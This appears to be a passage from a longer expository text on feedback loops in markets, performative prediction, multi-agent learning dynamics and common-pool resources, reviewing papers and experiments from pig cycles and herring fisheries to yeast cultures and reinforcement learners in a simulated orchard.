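A farmer has to decide how many pigs to raise long before knowing what they will sell for. Suppose every farmer expects last year's price to continue. After a year of high prices they all raise more pigs, and the price falls. They then cut back, and the shortage drives the price up again. Mordecai Ezekiel described such a cycle in the American pig market in 1925, and in 1934 Nicholas Kaldor named the underlying theory the cobweb theorem.

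Suppose the usual price is $10 and a bad year pushes it to $12. If farmers respond to each extra dollar by raising enough pigs to lower the next price by 80 cents, the price goes to $8.40, then $11.28, then $8.98, and gradually settles back towards $10. If their response lowers it by $1.25, the price goes to $7.50, then $13.13, then $6.09, and the swings keep growing.

The cycle would end if everybody expected $10, the only price that comes true when all farmers plan for it. *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that in cobweb market experiments with people, average prices are often close to such a self-fulfilling price, but prices vary far more than they would if everyone had rational expectations.

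Farmers can also help stabilize the market by adjusting their output only partway. *Inverse limits and statistical properties for chaotic implicitly defined economic models* (2011) describes a model in which producers move a fraction h of the way towards the output that looks most profitable. The equilibrium is unstable if 1 percent more supply lowers the price by more than (2 − h)/h percent. That limit is 1 percent for producers who adjust fully and 3 percent for those who go halfway. Well beyond the limit, prices can become chaotic.

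### Forecasts that affect what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasters in the same position as these farmers. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model by fitting it again to the new repayment data.

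A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error of all models when each is judged on the data it would produce.

One of their examples, applied here to loans with invented numbers, shows the difference. Suppose 70 percent of a group would repay at the interest rate a bank charges when it forecasts 50 percent repayment. Each percentage point added to the forecast lowers the interest rate, which raises repayment by 0.2 points. The first model forecasts 70 percent, and 74 percent repay. The bank retrains the model, which then forecasts 74 percent, and 74.8 percent repay. With further retraining, the forecasts settle at 75 percent, which is exactly the share that repays.

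This stable forecast is not optimal, meaning that it does not minimize the forecaster's average squared error. With a forecast of 83.3 percent, 76.7 percent would repay, yet the error would fall from 0.1875 to 0.1833. The forecast is too high, but it makes repayment more certain and therefore easier to predict. A bank could also make its customers very predictable by charging so much that nearly all of them default.

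### When retraining converges

Let s be the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the data can move when the model's settings move by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement of the data by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other. Their proof follows a change in the model through one round of retraining:

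1. The model moves by one unit, so the data move by at most s.
2. The slope of the loss, which is the measure of error that the model minimises, changes by at most β for each unit the data move. It therefore changes by at most sβ.
3. The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, so its lowest point moves by at most sβ/γ.

If s is less than γ/β, each retraining changes the model less than the one before, and the model converges to a unique stable point wherever it starts. For a forecast of a single number with squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is s < 1. The theorem also covers strategic classification, in which the data change because people game the rule.

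If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge whenever an app puts the chance of a jam at 50 percent or more. The bridge then stays clear when the app forecasts a jam, and jams when the app forecasts clear roads. No forecast is stable, and an app that retrains on the previous day's traffic alternates between the two forecasts forever.

Sudden jumps like this occur in practice. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Pupils' actual chances of graduating jump at that cutoff.

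### Two forecasters and one price

Now suppose that advisers forecast the price of pigs and farmers plan by the forecasts. A higher forecast leads to more pigs and a lower price:

price = m₀ + a × (sum of all forecasts), with m₀ = 17.6 and a = −0.6.

The stable forecast is $11 with one adviser and $8 if a second adviser with the same number of clients enters the market. Each adviser retrains every year by adopting last year's actual price as the new forecast. In the table, each case starts with a forecast that is $1 too high.

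| Year | One adviser | Two advisers | Two advisers who move halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 10.40 | 6.80 | 7.90 |
| 3 | 11.36 | 9.44 | 8.01 |
| 4 | 10.78 | 6.27 | 8.00 |
| 5 | 11.13 | 10.07 | 8.00 |

When one adviser's forecast is a dollar too high, the price ends up 60 cents too low, but when two advisers make the same mistake, it ends up $1.20 too low, so each correction is larger than the error it corrects. Neither adviser's method has changed, and either adviser's forecasts would converge if the other's stayed fixed.

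If both advisers move a fraction h of the way towards last year's price, each year multiplies the error by 1 − 2.2h, so they converge if h is below 2/2.2, or about 0.91. With N advisers, h must be below 2/(1 + 0.6N), which is about 0.29 for ten advisers and 0.03 for a hundred. A safe speed of learning depends on how many others are learning from the same price, and an adviser may not know that number.

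The two advisers could also take turns, with the second retraining only after the first's new forecast has changed the price. Their forecasts then go from 9.00 and 9.00 to 6.80 and 8.12 after one round, and to 8.65 and 7.54 after two. The errors shrink by an average of 40 percent per round.

Or they could use the average of all past prices. Their forecasts would then change less each time, from 9.00 to 6.80, 8.12 and 8.03, because each new price would count for less than the one before did. But they would adapt slowly if demand for pork changed.

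### Who influences whom

*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) extends the convergence condition to any network of learners. Its reflexivity matrix records how far each learner's model can move every other learner's best response. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks each time it passes through the network. Retraining converges if the radius is below 1. The radius is 0.6 for one pig-price adviser and 1.2 for two.

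An earlier condition added up the squares of all the influences, so it became harder to meet as the network grew. Suppose ten forecasters form a ring, each affecting only the next one's data with a strength of 0.6. The earlier measure is 0.6 × √10, or about 1.9, which is too high to guarantee convergence. The spectral radius is still 0.6, so errors shrink by 40 percent at every step and the ring converges.

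A system can have a radius above 1 without diverging, because the matrix records the size of each influence but not its direction. Suppose the second adviser's clients are butchers who stock up when they expect a high price, pushing the price up by 60 cents for every dollar in the forecast. The radius is still 1.2, but once both advisers have adopted the same price, their effects cancel and the price stays at 17.6.

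The radius would also be hard to calculate for a real market. Each entry in the matrix depends on what would have happened if another learner had used a different model, and an outside shock can move both learners at once.

### Stability at the cost of accuracy

*Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't require players to know how the data respond to them. In each round, the players estimate how much the latest change in the data has altered the slope of their losses. They then add a penalty for large decisions, strong enough to outweigh the estimated feedback. The data can respond in any way as long as the measured sensitivity is finite, which rules out jumps like the one on the bridge.

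The penalty changes the equilibrium as well as the path to it. If the original loss for the two pig-price advisers is half the squared error, the method would add a penalty of 0.76 times the square of the forecast, using the safety margin from Zhong and colleagues' experiments. The forecasts would then converge to about $4.73, while the actual price would be $11.92. Each forecast would minimise the penalised loss but be more than $7 too low every year. Moving halfway makes the advisers converge without this error.

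The method did well in three simulated games: two competing prediction platforms, 28 oil-exporting countries, and Uber and Lyft setting prices in Boston. It reached an equilibrium within ten rounds in each game. The two platforms made very small errors, perhaps because the quantities they predicted were centred on zero, where a penalty on large values does little harm.

In one version of the oil game, the exporters earned about $618 billion in total with a penalty on changes in exports, compared with $85 billion under ordinary retraining. The penalty probably raised earnings by discouraging each country from flooding the market, not by improving forecasts. A real exporter might not accept a penalty that rivals could ignore.

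Strong feedback may do less harm when part of the data doesn't respond to the model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that even a small stable signal can make retraining converge, if the learner suitably normalises or regularises the model.

### From overshooting to chaos

The two advisers' errors grow without limit because nothing in the example bounds their forecasts. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners whose models must stay within a fixed range. An example is a group of hedge funds that each predict a price from several economic indicators, using weights that add up to 1. The funds' trading moves the price against their predictions, and their combined influence is L.

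After each round, every fund multiplies each of its weights by a factor, which is smaller for weights that add more to the fund's error. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The learning rate η sets how strong this correction is. For any set of influences, the funds converge to a stable and optimal point if their learning rates are small enough and not too unequal, under some technical conditions.

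But at any learning rate, the system becomes chaotic if the funds have enough influence. Piliouras and Yu prove this for two indicators that are not too strongly correlated and funds that all learn at the same rate. The influence may come from one very large fund or from many small ones. The chaotic system has cycles of every length. It also has infinitely many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate.

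In their simulation, the weight p on the first indicator has a stable value of 0.7 and follows the rule

next p = p / [p + (1 − p)e^(u(p − 0.7))], with u = 20η(1 + L).

At η = 0.05 and L = 14, u is 15. Starting from 0.20, the weight goes to 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96. The corrections are too large, as they were for the two advisers, but the weight must stay between 0 and 1, so it repeatedly moves away from 0.7 and back towards it.

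Near the stable point, each round multiplies a small error by 1 − 0.21u. Errors shrink only if u is below about 9.5, which at this learning rate means an influence below about 8.5. If each fund has an influence of 1, eight funds can settle, but fourteen produce chaos. The fourteen could settle by lowering their learning rate below about 0.032.

Slower learning doesn't always prevent chaos. *Learning in Markets* (2021) finds chaos among competing firms even when their step size shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of firms. In the pig market, by contrast, a step size proportional to 1/n guarantees convergence if the constant is small enough. The paper attributes the chaos mainly to each firm using its own power over the price.

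### Models that are stable on average

Farina and Perdomo require only that a learning method have no regret, a weaker condition than convergence. A method has no regret if, in the long run, its average loss is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. They prove that picking at random among all the models such a method has produced gives a mixture that is performatively stable in the long run. This holds however the data respond to the forecasts, even if the response is discontinuous, and for several forecasters at once.

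The bridge has no single stable forecast, but it has a stable mixture of forecasts. If the app retrains on all past days instead of only the last one, its forecasts approach 50 percent, and the bridge jams on about half the days. No fixed forecast would have had a lower average error on those days. By allowing mixtures, Farina and Perdomo also avoid having to find a single stable model, which can be computationally intractable when feedback is strong.

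Regret compares models in hindsight on the same data, although a different model would have produced different data. The stable and optimal loan forecasts differ for the same reason. A bank that forecasts 75 percent has no regret, because 75 percent of its customers repay. Forecasting 83.3 percent gives a better result, but only after customers have responded to that forecast.

### The environment as another player

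*Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) also gives a result about averages, for populations whose game changes as they play. It shows that some of these games are equivalent to a larger game with fixed payoffs, in which the environment is another player.

One of their examples is a population that plays rock-paper-scissors while using several resources. Let yᵢ be the share of strategy i and wᵢ the share of the environment made up of the resource that favours it. When strategy i meets strategy j, i gets the usual rock-paper-scissors payoff plus μ(wᵢ − wⱼ), where μ is the strength of the environment's effect. A resource's share shrinks when the strategy that uses it is common.

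Averaged over all opponents, the extra payoff to strategy i is μwᵢ minus an amount that is the same for every strategy. Because it is the same for every strategy, the subtracted amount has no effect under replicator dynamics. The population therefore behaves as if it were playing against a second player with mixed strategy w and gaining μ whenever their choices match.

The resource shares change exactly as a second player's strategy would if that player lost 1 at every match. Multiplying the second player's payoffs by μ makes the gains and losses cancel, so this is a rescaled zero-sum game. The equation for the resources has the same form as the replicator equation, although the environment makes no choices.

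The rewriting works for any number of populations and environments, provided each environment responds only to populations and the interactions have this general form. The results about long-run behaviour also require the larger game to be a rescaled zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which every strategy survives. Skoulakis and colleagues mention the resource model of Weitz and colleagues as motivation, but prove these results for the zero-sum class.

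In that class, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely many times, instead of settling at the equilibrium. This is called Poincaré recurrence. Unlike a neutral orbit, the path need not repeat exactly.

### Why play returns

Recurrence follows because the motion preserves volume and every path stays bounded. The proof tracks all the points in a small region of possible starting points at once.

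1. After 1, 2, 3 or more units of time, the points occupy new regions. These may have very different shapes, but each has the same volume as the original.
2. All of them lie in the same bounded space, so there isn't room for them to stay separate forever. If the original region fills a thousandth of the space, at least two of any 1,001 regions must overlap.
3. Suppose the regions at times 300 and 700 overlap. Running the motion backwards for 300 units shows that the original region overlaps with the region at time 400. Some points therefore return after 400 units.
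4. Now take only the points that never return. Their regions can never overlap, so they would need unlimited space if they had any volume at all. Almost every point therefore returns.

The original region can be as small as one likes, so the returns can be as close as one likes.

In the earlier spring equation, friction entered through the sum of each variable's effect on itself, which determined whether swings grew or shrank. With more variables, Liouville's formula uses the same sum to give the rate at which volume grows or shrinks. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) applies the formula to the logarithms of the ratios between strategies' shares. In these coordinates the sum is zero, so volume stays constant. When a player faces another player, the payoff to each of the player's strategies doesn't depend on the player's own mix, so there are no self-effects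 to add up. In rock-paper-scissors within one population, the self-effects cancel because one strategy's gain is another's loss.

A conserved quantity keeps the paths bounded, as in the mirror-image game. Here the quantity is a weighted sum of the logarithms of all the shares. If any share fell to zero, the sum would fall to minus infinity, so every share must stay above some minimum.

The reasoning for the averages is much the same as in the mirror-image game. The logarithm of the ratio between two strategies' shares stays bounded, so the difference in their payoffs must average zero over a long time. The time-averaged mix therefore leaves every player indifferent between strategies, as an equilibrium does. If the equilibrium is unique, the average shares and payoffs converge to its values. Skoulakis and colleagues give an efficient way to calculate them.

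### What an average can hide

Recurrence applies to bad states as well as good ones, so a path that has passed close to exhaustion will almost always pass close to it again. A regulator can predict the average stock, but the average doesn't show how low the stock will fall, because all the loops of the mirror-image game have the same average, including those that nearly empty the stock.

If one of those dips does permanent damage, the theorem no longer applies. Its proof relies on running the motion backwards, which is impossible once a stock is extinct, because many different histories lead to that same state. A fishery that collapses in its third cycle has a long-run average stock close to zero, however healthy the first two cycles were.

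The returns can also take too long to matter. The upper bound on the expected return time generally grows exponentially with the number of players. Skoulakis and colleagues simulated 64 players and displayed their strategies as coloured squares that at first formed a picture of Pikachu. A rough version of the picture reappeared within several hundred steps, but a clearer one took more than 100,000.

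Most natural stocks probably don't meet the zero-sum condition. A fish population that corrects itself damps the dynamics, so volume in state space shrinks, and the system can settle or approach a limit cycle without returning to its start. Boone and Piliouras prove that even in zero-sum games within a single population, play is recurrent only if some equilibrium includes every strategy. Otherwise, the strategies that belong to no equilibrium die out.

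Finally, the theorem requires continuous time, while most learning systems update in steps. For example, suppose a point moves round a circle by taking straight steps along its direction of motion, each a tenth of the radius long. Every step ends slightly outside the circle, and after one turn the radius has grown by about 37 percent. With steps a tenth as long, it grows by about 3 percent per turn, which still adds up. Boone and Piliouras cite the same result for zero-sum games, where the step-by-step version of replicator dynamics drifts towards the boundary and some strategies come close to extinction.

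## Evidence from microbes, fisheries and laboratory groups

A fishery whose catch rises and falls every twenty years may be going through the cycle of restraint and overuse that Weitz and colleagues describe, or the catch may just be following sea temperature. The cycle is strategic only if changes in behaviour and changes in the stock drive each other, which is hard to establish from catch records.

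### What would count as evidence

Researchers have to measure both behaviour and the stock, because a catch can fall either when crews hold back or when the fish have gone. They also have to show that each affects the other, ideally by holding one constant. If someone restocked a lake to the same level every week and its anglers still swung between restraint and overuse, the stock could not be causing the swings. The record has to cover several cycles, since oscillations that are dying out look much like a lasting cycle at first.

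Regular swings can have other causes, which researchers need to rule out:

- When rabbits are plentiful, foxes multiply until the rabbits run short and the foxes starve. Both numbers cycle, although no fox changes its behaviour. A human population that grows in good times and shrinks in bad ones can do the same.
- Weather can raise and lower a stock whatever its users do.
- Prices can draw boats into a fishery, or push them out, without any change in the number of fish.
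- Delays within the stock can make it oscillate under constant use. If fish take four years to mature, one strong generation can lead to another four years later.

In both strategic cycles and predator-prey cycles, use peaks before the stock reaches its lowest point, and the stock starts to recover while use is still falling. Researchers therefore can't tell the two apart by the order of events, and need to know whether individual users changed their behavior or only the number of users changed.

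### Yeast that share an enzyme

Microbes make these tests much easier. Yeast can go through about ten generations a day in a laboratory, where the temperature is constant and nothing eats the cells.

Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, grew budding yeast on sucrose, or table sugar. Some cells, the producers, made an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose, which yeast can use more easily. The enzyme works outside the cell membrane, so about 99 percent of these simple sugars drift away to other cells. The other cells, the non-producers, came from a strain that lacked the gene for the enzyme.

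Producers are the cooperators here, and non-producers are the defectors. The stock is the population itself, because a denser culture with the same share of producers makes more glucose. The feedback has four steps:

1. In a dense culture, glucose is plentiful. Non-producers grow faster because they don't spend energy on the enzyme, so the share of producers falls.
2. With fewer producers, the culture makes less glucose and the population shrinks.
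3. In a sparse culture, the 1 percent that producers keep for themselves gives them the advantage, and their share rises.
4. Once there are enough producers, glucose becomes plentiful again and the population recovers.

So the payoffs really do reverse with the stock, as Weitz and colleagues assume.

Every day, Sanchez and Gore moved 1/667 of each culture into fresh liquid, so a culture had to grow 667-fold in a day to keep its size. The strains carried fluorescent proteins of different colours so that they could be counted separately. Sanchez and Gore started 60 cultures with different densities and shares of producers and followed them for five days. They then started another 60 near the expected equilibrium and followed those for eight days.

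The first mixed cultures followed clear spirals when population size was plotted against the share of producers, although their changes over time seemed erratic. Cultures on one side of a dividing line in this plot spiralled towards an equilibrium of about 57,800 cells per microlitre, of which 8.6 percent were producers, while those on the other side died out. The share of producers was rising in the dying cultures too, but the cells could not multiply fast enough to offset the daily dilution.

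Two comparisons support the claim that the feedback runs both ways. Cultures made up only of producers quickly reached a stable size or collapsed, instead of spiralling. The feedback also did not appear in earlier studies, which reset the density to the same value at the start of each growth period. In one of those studies, described in *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, the two strains usually came to coexist.

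This is strong evidence for a coupled game, but not for a lasting cycle, because the spirals shrink.

The equilibrium was also more fragile than the population's size suggested. The mixed population was only about 3 percent smaller than a pure population of producers, but it contained about a twelfth as many producers. To test whether this mattered, Sanchez and Gore diluted some cultures 32,000-fold on a single day. By the figures above, that would leave about 370 producers in each pure culture and about 30 in each mixed one. All six pure cultures recovered, but all six mixed cultures died out.

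The speed of change also mattered. When Sanchez and Gore raised the daily dilution from 667 to 1,739 in one step, only one of six mixed cultures survived. When they kept the cultures at an intermediate dilution for ten days before raising it to 1,739, all six survived, because the gradual change gave the share of producers time to rise. Total cell counts alone would have given little warning of either danger.

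*Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* objects to treating enzyme production as cooperation. Producers keep some of the glucose, which gives them a growth advantage when they are rare, so ordinary competition between two strains could explain why both survive. This is a fair objection to calling the yeast a pure social dilemma, but it matters less for the feedback, because a coupled game requires only that each strain's growth depend on a stock that both strains change.

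### Oscillating and recovering bacteria

The best candidate for a lasting oscillation comes from two engineered strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One makes too much methionine, an amino acid that cells need, and the other can't make any and depends on the surplus. *Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations* describes 90-day cultures of the two strains, with and without periods of starvation. Longer periods of feast and famine made the two strains' shares oscillate.

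The oscillation depends partly on a rhythm that the researchers imposed, so it isn't clear that the strains would keep cycling without it. The researchers also measured the shares only every ten days, so the whole experiment has about ten data points, enough to show large swings but not much detail about their shape.

Another experiment suggests how a system could recover after a collapse. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) engineered bacteria whose shared product lets them survive a lethal stress. They found that a population crash caused by non-producers can help rescue the producers. The effect depends on how the bacteria are arranged in space and how much they need the product.

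A made-up example shows why separation can help. Suppose a crash leaves two groups of 100 cells, one with 90 producers and the other with 10. The first group grows to 1,000 cells, and its share of producers falls to 85 percent. The second doesn't grow, and its share falls to 5 percent. The share of producers has fallen in both groups but risen from 50 to 78 percent of all the cells.

### Herring boats and seal hunters

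In fisheries, researchers can often count the boats that take part each year. If boats join when fishing is profitable and leave when it isn't, their number measures how heavily people use the stock.

*The Dynamics of an Open Access Fishery* (Bjørndal and Conrad, 1987) studies North Sea herring from 1963 to 1977. Norwegian boats began fishing there in 1963 with purse seines, large nets that close around a whole school of fish. By the mid-1970s the stock was severely depleted, and in 1977 Norway and the European Economic Community agreed to close the fishery.

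Bjørndal and Conrad estimated how a year's herring catch depended on the stock and the number of boats. According to their formula, halving the stock cut a boat's catch by only about a third, because herring gather in schools that crews can find electronically even when few fish remain. Scarcity therefore gave crews only a weak reason to leave the fishery, and a price rise of about 48 percent would have made up for the lost income.

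Doubling the number of herring boats raised the catch per boat by about 28 percent, presumably because crews told one another where the schools were. The standard fishery model leaves out this effect and never produces a lasting cycle. Crews also had to commit to a whole season at a time, and this delay can cause cycles too. In a simpler model with yearly decisions and illustrative numbers, Bjørndal and Conrad found that a spiral towards equilibrium turned into a limit cycle when the fleet responded 75 percent more strongly to profits.

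Even so, the herring fishery did not complete a cycle. In a simulation with the prices and costs of the time, the stock rose until 1965 and then fell every year. The real fleet did respond, with Norwegian boats leaving quickly after 1968, but the remaining boats could still catch herring faster than the stock replaced them. At 1975 prices and costs, the fishery should have reached equilibrium at about 430,000 tonnes of herring, but the simulated stock fell below that level and kept falling. If the price had jumped to 2,000 kroner a tonne in 1978 and costs had stayed the same, the simulated herring would have died out in 1983.

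The simulation only roughly matches the record. Its herring stock is larger than biologists' estimates until 1973 and smaller afterwards. It also measures the whole international fleet in equivalents of Norwegian boats, because data on the other countries' boats were missing.

The real stock had recovered to about 600,000 tonnes by 1983, after a fishing ban that lasted until 1981. A graph of those twenty years would look like a large part of a cycle, with a long fall and the start of a recovery. But governments imposed the ban, and nobody knows whether the boats would have left in time without it.

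Bjørndal and Conrad contrast their herring results with James Wilen's 1976 study of fur seal exploitation, which a journal reprinted as *Common Property Resources and the Dynamics of Overexploitation* (2018). In Wilen's results, the seal stock began to grow again and completed the first loop of a spiral towards equilibrium. This is closer to the cycle of restraint and overuse than anything in the herring data, but it is only one loop of a shrinking spiral.

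### The dispute over Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is probably the most famous example of a society that ruined itself by overusing a resource. In the familiar account, the islanders cut down their forest, and most of the population then died from hunger and war before Europeans arrived in 1722.

In 1998 the economists James Brander and Scott Taylor turned this account into a model. The island's forest and soil form a single renewable stock that everyone can use. The population grows when the harvest per person is large and shrinks when it is small. With the numbers they chose, 40 settlers become about 10,000 people, and by 1722 only about 3,800 are left.

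The model uses predator-prey equations. The people in it never choose between restraint and overuse. They spend the same share of their working time on harvesting however little forest remains, and only their number changes. Near the model's equilibrium, each full swing takes almost 1,500 years and is about a fifth the size of the one before. So even if the model were right, Rapa Nui would be an example of a boom and bust that dies away, not a strategic cycle.

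The population collapse itself is now in doubt. In 2024 a team led by Víctor Moreno-Mayar published an analysis of the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. A population that shrinks to a small fraction of its size loses genetic variety, and the loss remains detectable in its descendants for many generations. The team found no sign of such a crash in the 1600s. The population seems to have grown steadily until the 1860s, when slave raids from Peru and then epidemics devastated it.

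Genomes can't show what happened to the trees. The island did lose its forest, but researchers disagree about how much of the loss was due to the islanders and how much to rats that ate the palm nuts. A mild decline in population might also leave no clear genetic trace. But Brander and Taylor chose their model's numbers to reproduce a collapse that the archaeology of the time seemed to show, so the model isn't independent evidence that the collapse happened.

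### Groups that log a virtual forest

Laboratory games remove weather and changing prices, and they record every decision. In *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures* (2020), Jusup, Maciel-Cardoso and colleagues had 186 people log virtual forests for 50 rounds in 31 groups of six. The players were 96 students in Xi'an, China, and 90 members of the public in Zaragoza, Spain. Their earnings depended on their profits in the game.

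Each forest started with 400 trees. Keeping about 151 would have given the best lasting yield, and below 100 the forest stopped growing back. Players could see how many trees were left but did not know either of these figures.

| State of the forest after 50 rounds | Groups in China | Groups in Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the best level | 1 | 1 |
| Steady, but overused | 7 | 7 |
| Still shrinking | 6 | 0 |
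| Too few trees to recover | 1 | 7 |

(The published breakdown accounts for only 15 of the 16 Chinese groups.)

No overused forest recovered during the game, so none of them completed even one cycle.

Spanish players logged less as the trees disappeared, while Chinese players logged more, apparently to make up for smaller harvests. Even so, far more Spanish forests than Chinese ones collapsed. The Spanish players had started more aggressively, and many reduced their logging too late. In the Spanish groups whose forests collapsed, about 45 percent of players logged hard in the first half of the game and very little in the second.

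In both countries, players' own decisions from up to five rounds back predicted their logging better than the number of trees did. Jusup and colleagues call this inertia and compare it to driving partly blind. Some of the inertia may come from the software, which repeated a player's last decision if they did not answer within 30 seconds. This happened in 14.3 percent of decisions in China and 4.5 percent in Spain. But a slow response to the stock makes the models overshoot, so inertia in real users would make swings more likely if the stock could recover.

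In the forest game, scarcity gave players little incentive to log less. Logging had a cost, but according to the game's formulas it lost money only when no more than about 57 trees were left, long after the forest had stopped growing back. Until then, a player who considered only the current round's profit always did best by logging as much as possible.

### Changing the rewards and the threshold

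In *The emergence of cooperation from shared goals in the Systemic Sustainability Game*, Tu, D'Odorico and colleagues (2021) tested whether different rewards could prevent a collapse. They ran three online experiments at Yunnan University in China and three at the University of California, Berkeley, each with two groups of 20. At every step, players chose between two harvests, one 57 percent larger than the other. In the first set of games, players earned money for their own harvest. In the second, only the group with the larger total harvest earned money, which its members shared in proportion to what each had harvested.

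The table gives the approximate share of players who were holding back once behaviour had settled. The last column, calculated from the game's equation, shows the stock that share could sustain.

| Rewards | Place | Players holding back | Sustainable stock, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual** | China | 20% | 0% |
| **Individual** | United States | 40% | 6% |
| **Shared** | United States | 60% | 14% |
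| **Shared** | China | 80% | 22% |

The stock can last only if more than a quarter of players hold back. Players usually exhausted it before the game was due to end when rewards were individual, but usually sustained it when rewards were shared.

Tu and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared goal. That is plausible, but every group played ten games with individual rewards before it played any with shared ones. By then the players had seen the resource run out several times, so some of the improvement could be due to experience. The experiment would have been more convincing if half the groups had played in the opposite order.

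An individual always earned more in the current step by taking the larger harvest, whether the stock was full or nearly empty. These games could therefore show whether people would hold back, but scarcity never made holding back the better-paid choice.

In the Sustainability Game of Buechel and colleagues, published in 2025, the stock can't grow. Each player starts with 100 points, decides how many to put into a common account, and keeps the rest. If a group of four puts in at least half of its points, everyone receives the same number of points again in the next period. If it puts in less, the next allowance shrinks in proportion. Contributions of 40 points each, for example, permanently reduce it from 100 to 80.

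The experiment had 282 participants and three treatments. The first was the game just described. In the second, one person played alone, and in the third, a group of four had to put in only a quarter of its points.

| | Four players | One player | Four players, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 124 | 30 | 128 |
| **Periods in which the threshold was met** | 37% | 67% | 62% |
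| **Games with no loss in the first five periods** | 11% | 34% | 22% |
| **Average allowance after five periods** | 47 | 65 | 74 |

Playing with others made people less likely to preserve the resource, but people who played alone still damaged it in two thirds of their games. Some overuse in experiments therefore comes from people misjudging the game or preferring to take the points now, rather than from strategic play.

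The participants were also less selfish than the theory predicts. In the first treatment, the only symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium is to contribute nothing, but players contributed nothing or almost nothing in only about 12 percent of their decisions. Lowering the threshold made people more willing to contribute what was needed, although part of the benefit arose simply because the same contribution went further toward meeting it.

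### Pairs who harvest in real time

*An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game* (Benchekroun, Engle-Warnick and Tasneem, 2014) describes a game in which the stock could recover. In 67 pairs, players harvested a shared stock and could change their harvest rates at any moment. The stock grew by 7 percent per unit of time, and a player's payoff was highest at a harvest rate of 1. A stock of about 28.6 would let both players harvest at that rate forever, but the games started with a stock of only 7 or 14, so players had to harvest less at first to earn more later.

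In the last game, 25 pairs built up a stock that could sustain the best harvest rate, 9 ran their stock down to zero, and the other 33 ended in between. Over the six games that counted for payment, 270 of the 402 plays reached a steady state. Some players reached one with a simple rule, taking little or nothing until the stock was large and then harvesting at a constant rate.

The more aggressive pairs tended to settle at higher harvest rates when the starting stock was 14 instead of 7, but the starting stock made no difference to the pairs who did best. Benchekroun and colleagues conclude that a manager can improve results by ensuring that a resource is healthy before people start to use it.

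The participants may have been better than average at this task, because they first had to pass a test of controlling the stock alone, which 25 people failed. Each game also lasted at most four minutes, so a slow oscillation could have gone unnoticed among the plays that did not settle.

People outside the laboratory can change the rules, which most of these games forbid. Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) gave participants that option in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*. Groups of five collected tokens on a shared screen, and new tokens appeared only next to existing ones. About half of the participants were willing to pay for a rule that divided the screen into private plots. If real users adopt such a rule when a stock runs low, the stock's recovery can look like the upward half of a cycle, as the herring's did.

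### How often sustained cycles have appeared

Sustained strategic cycles are rare in this evidence. None of the fishery or human studies recorded one, and the *E. coli* oscillations depended on an imposed feast-and-famine cycle. The yeast and the fur seals followed shrinking spirals. Sixteen of the virtual forests were steady at the end, and 14 were still shrinking or past recovery. Janssen and colleagues write that people generally overharvest renewable resources when no rules limit access, both in the field and in the laboratory.

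This is only weak evidence against the theory of cycles, because most of the human experiments could not have produced a cycle. Either scarcity did not make restraint advantageous in time, or the stock could not recover. In the yeast experiment, the payoffs reversed while recovery was still possible, which is the main condition for a cycle, and the experiment produced turning paths.

A fair test with people would need the same reversal and many rounds. In the mirror-image game at ε = 0.1, one small loop takes about 30 units of strategy time. If players took about one round per unit to change their behaviour, three loops would take about 90 rounds. The forest game lasted 50 rounds, and most plays of the Sustainability Game ended within five.

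## AI agents that share a resource

Human volunteers rarely play a resource game for more than 50 rounds, but programs can play thousands of games. A reinforcement learner starts by acting at random and adjusts its internal settings according to the rewards it receives, so its behaviour changes from game to game. An agent built on a language model usually keeps the same settings and adapts to what is in its prompt, a description of the situation that sometimes comes with notes on earlier rounds. It reads the prompt and writes down what it will do.

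### Learning to harvest apples

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put reinforcement learners in a simulated orchard, where each earned a reward for every apple it picked. Apples grew back faster when there were other apples nearby, and a patch that the agents had picked clean stayed empty until the game reset, about every 1,000 steps.

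An agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three stages:

1. For about 900 games, agents were poor at finding apples, so the orchard stayed healthy.
2. They then became good at it and stripped the orchard about halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.
3. After about 1,500 games the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level.

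The recovery depended on a beam that agents could fire to remove another agent for 25 steps. They learned to use it when apples were scarce, which left fewer agents harvesting at any time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned to harvest much less sustainably. When only one of twelve agents had the beam, that agent took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others.

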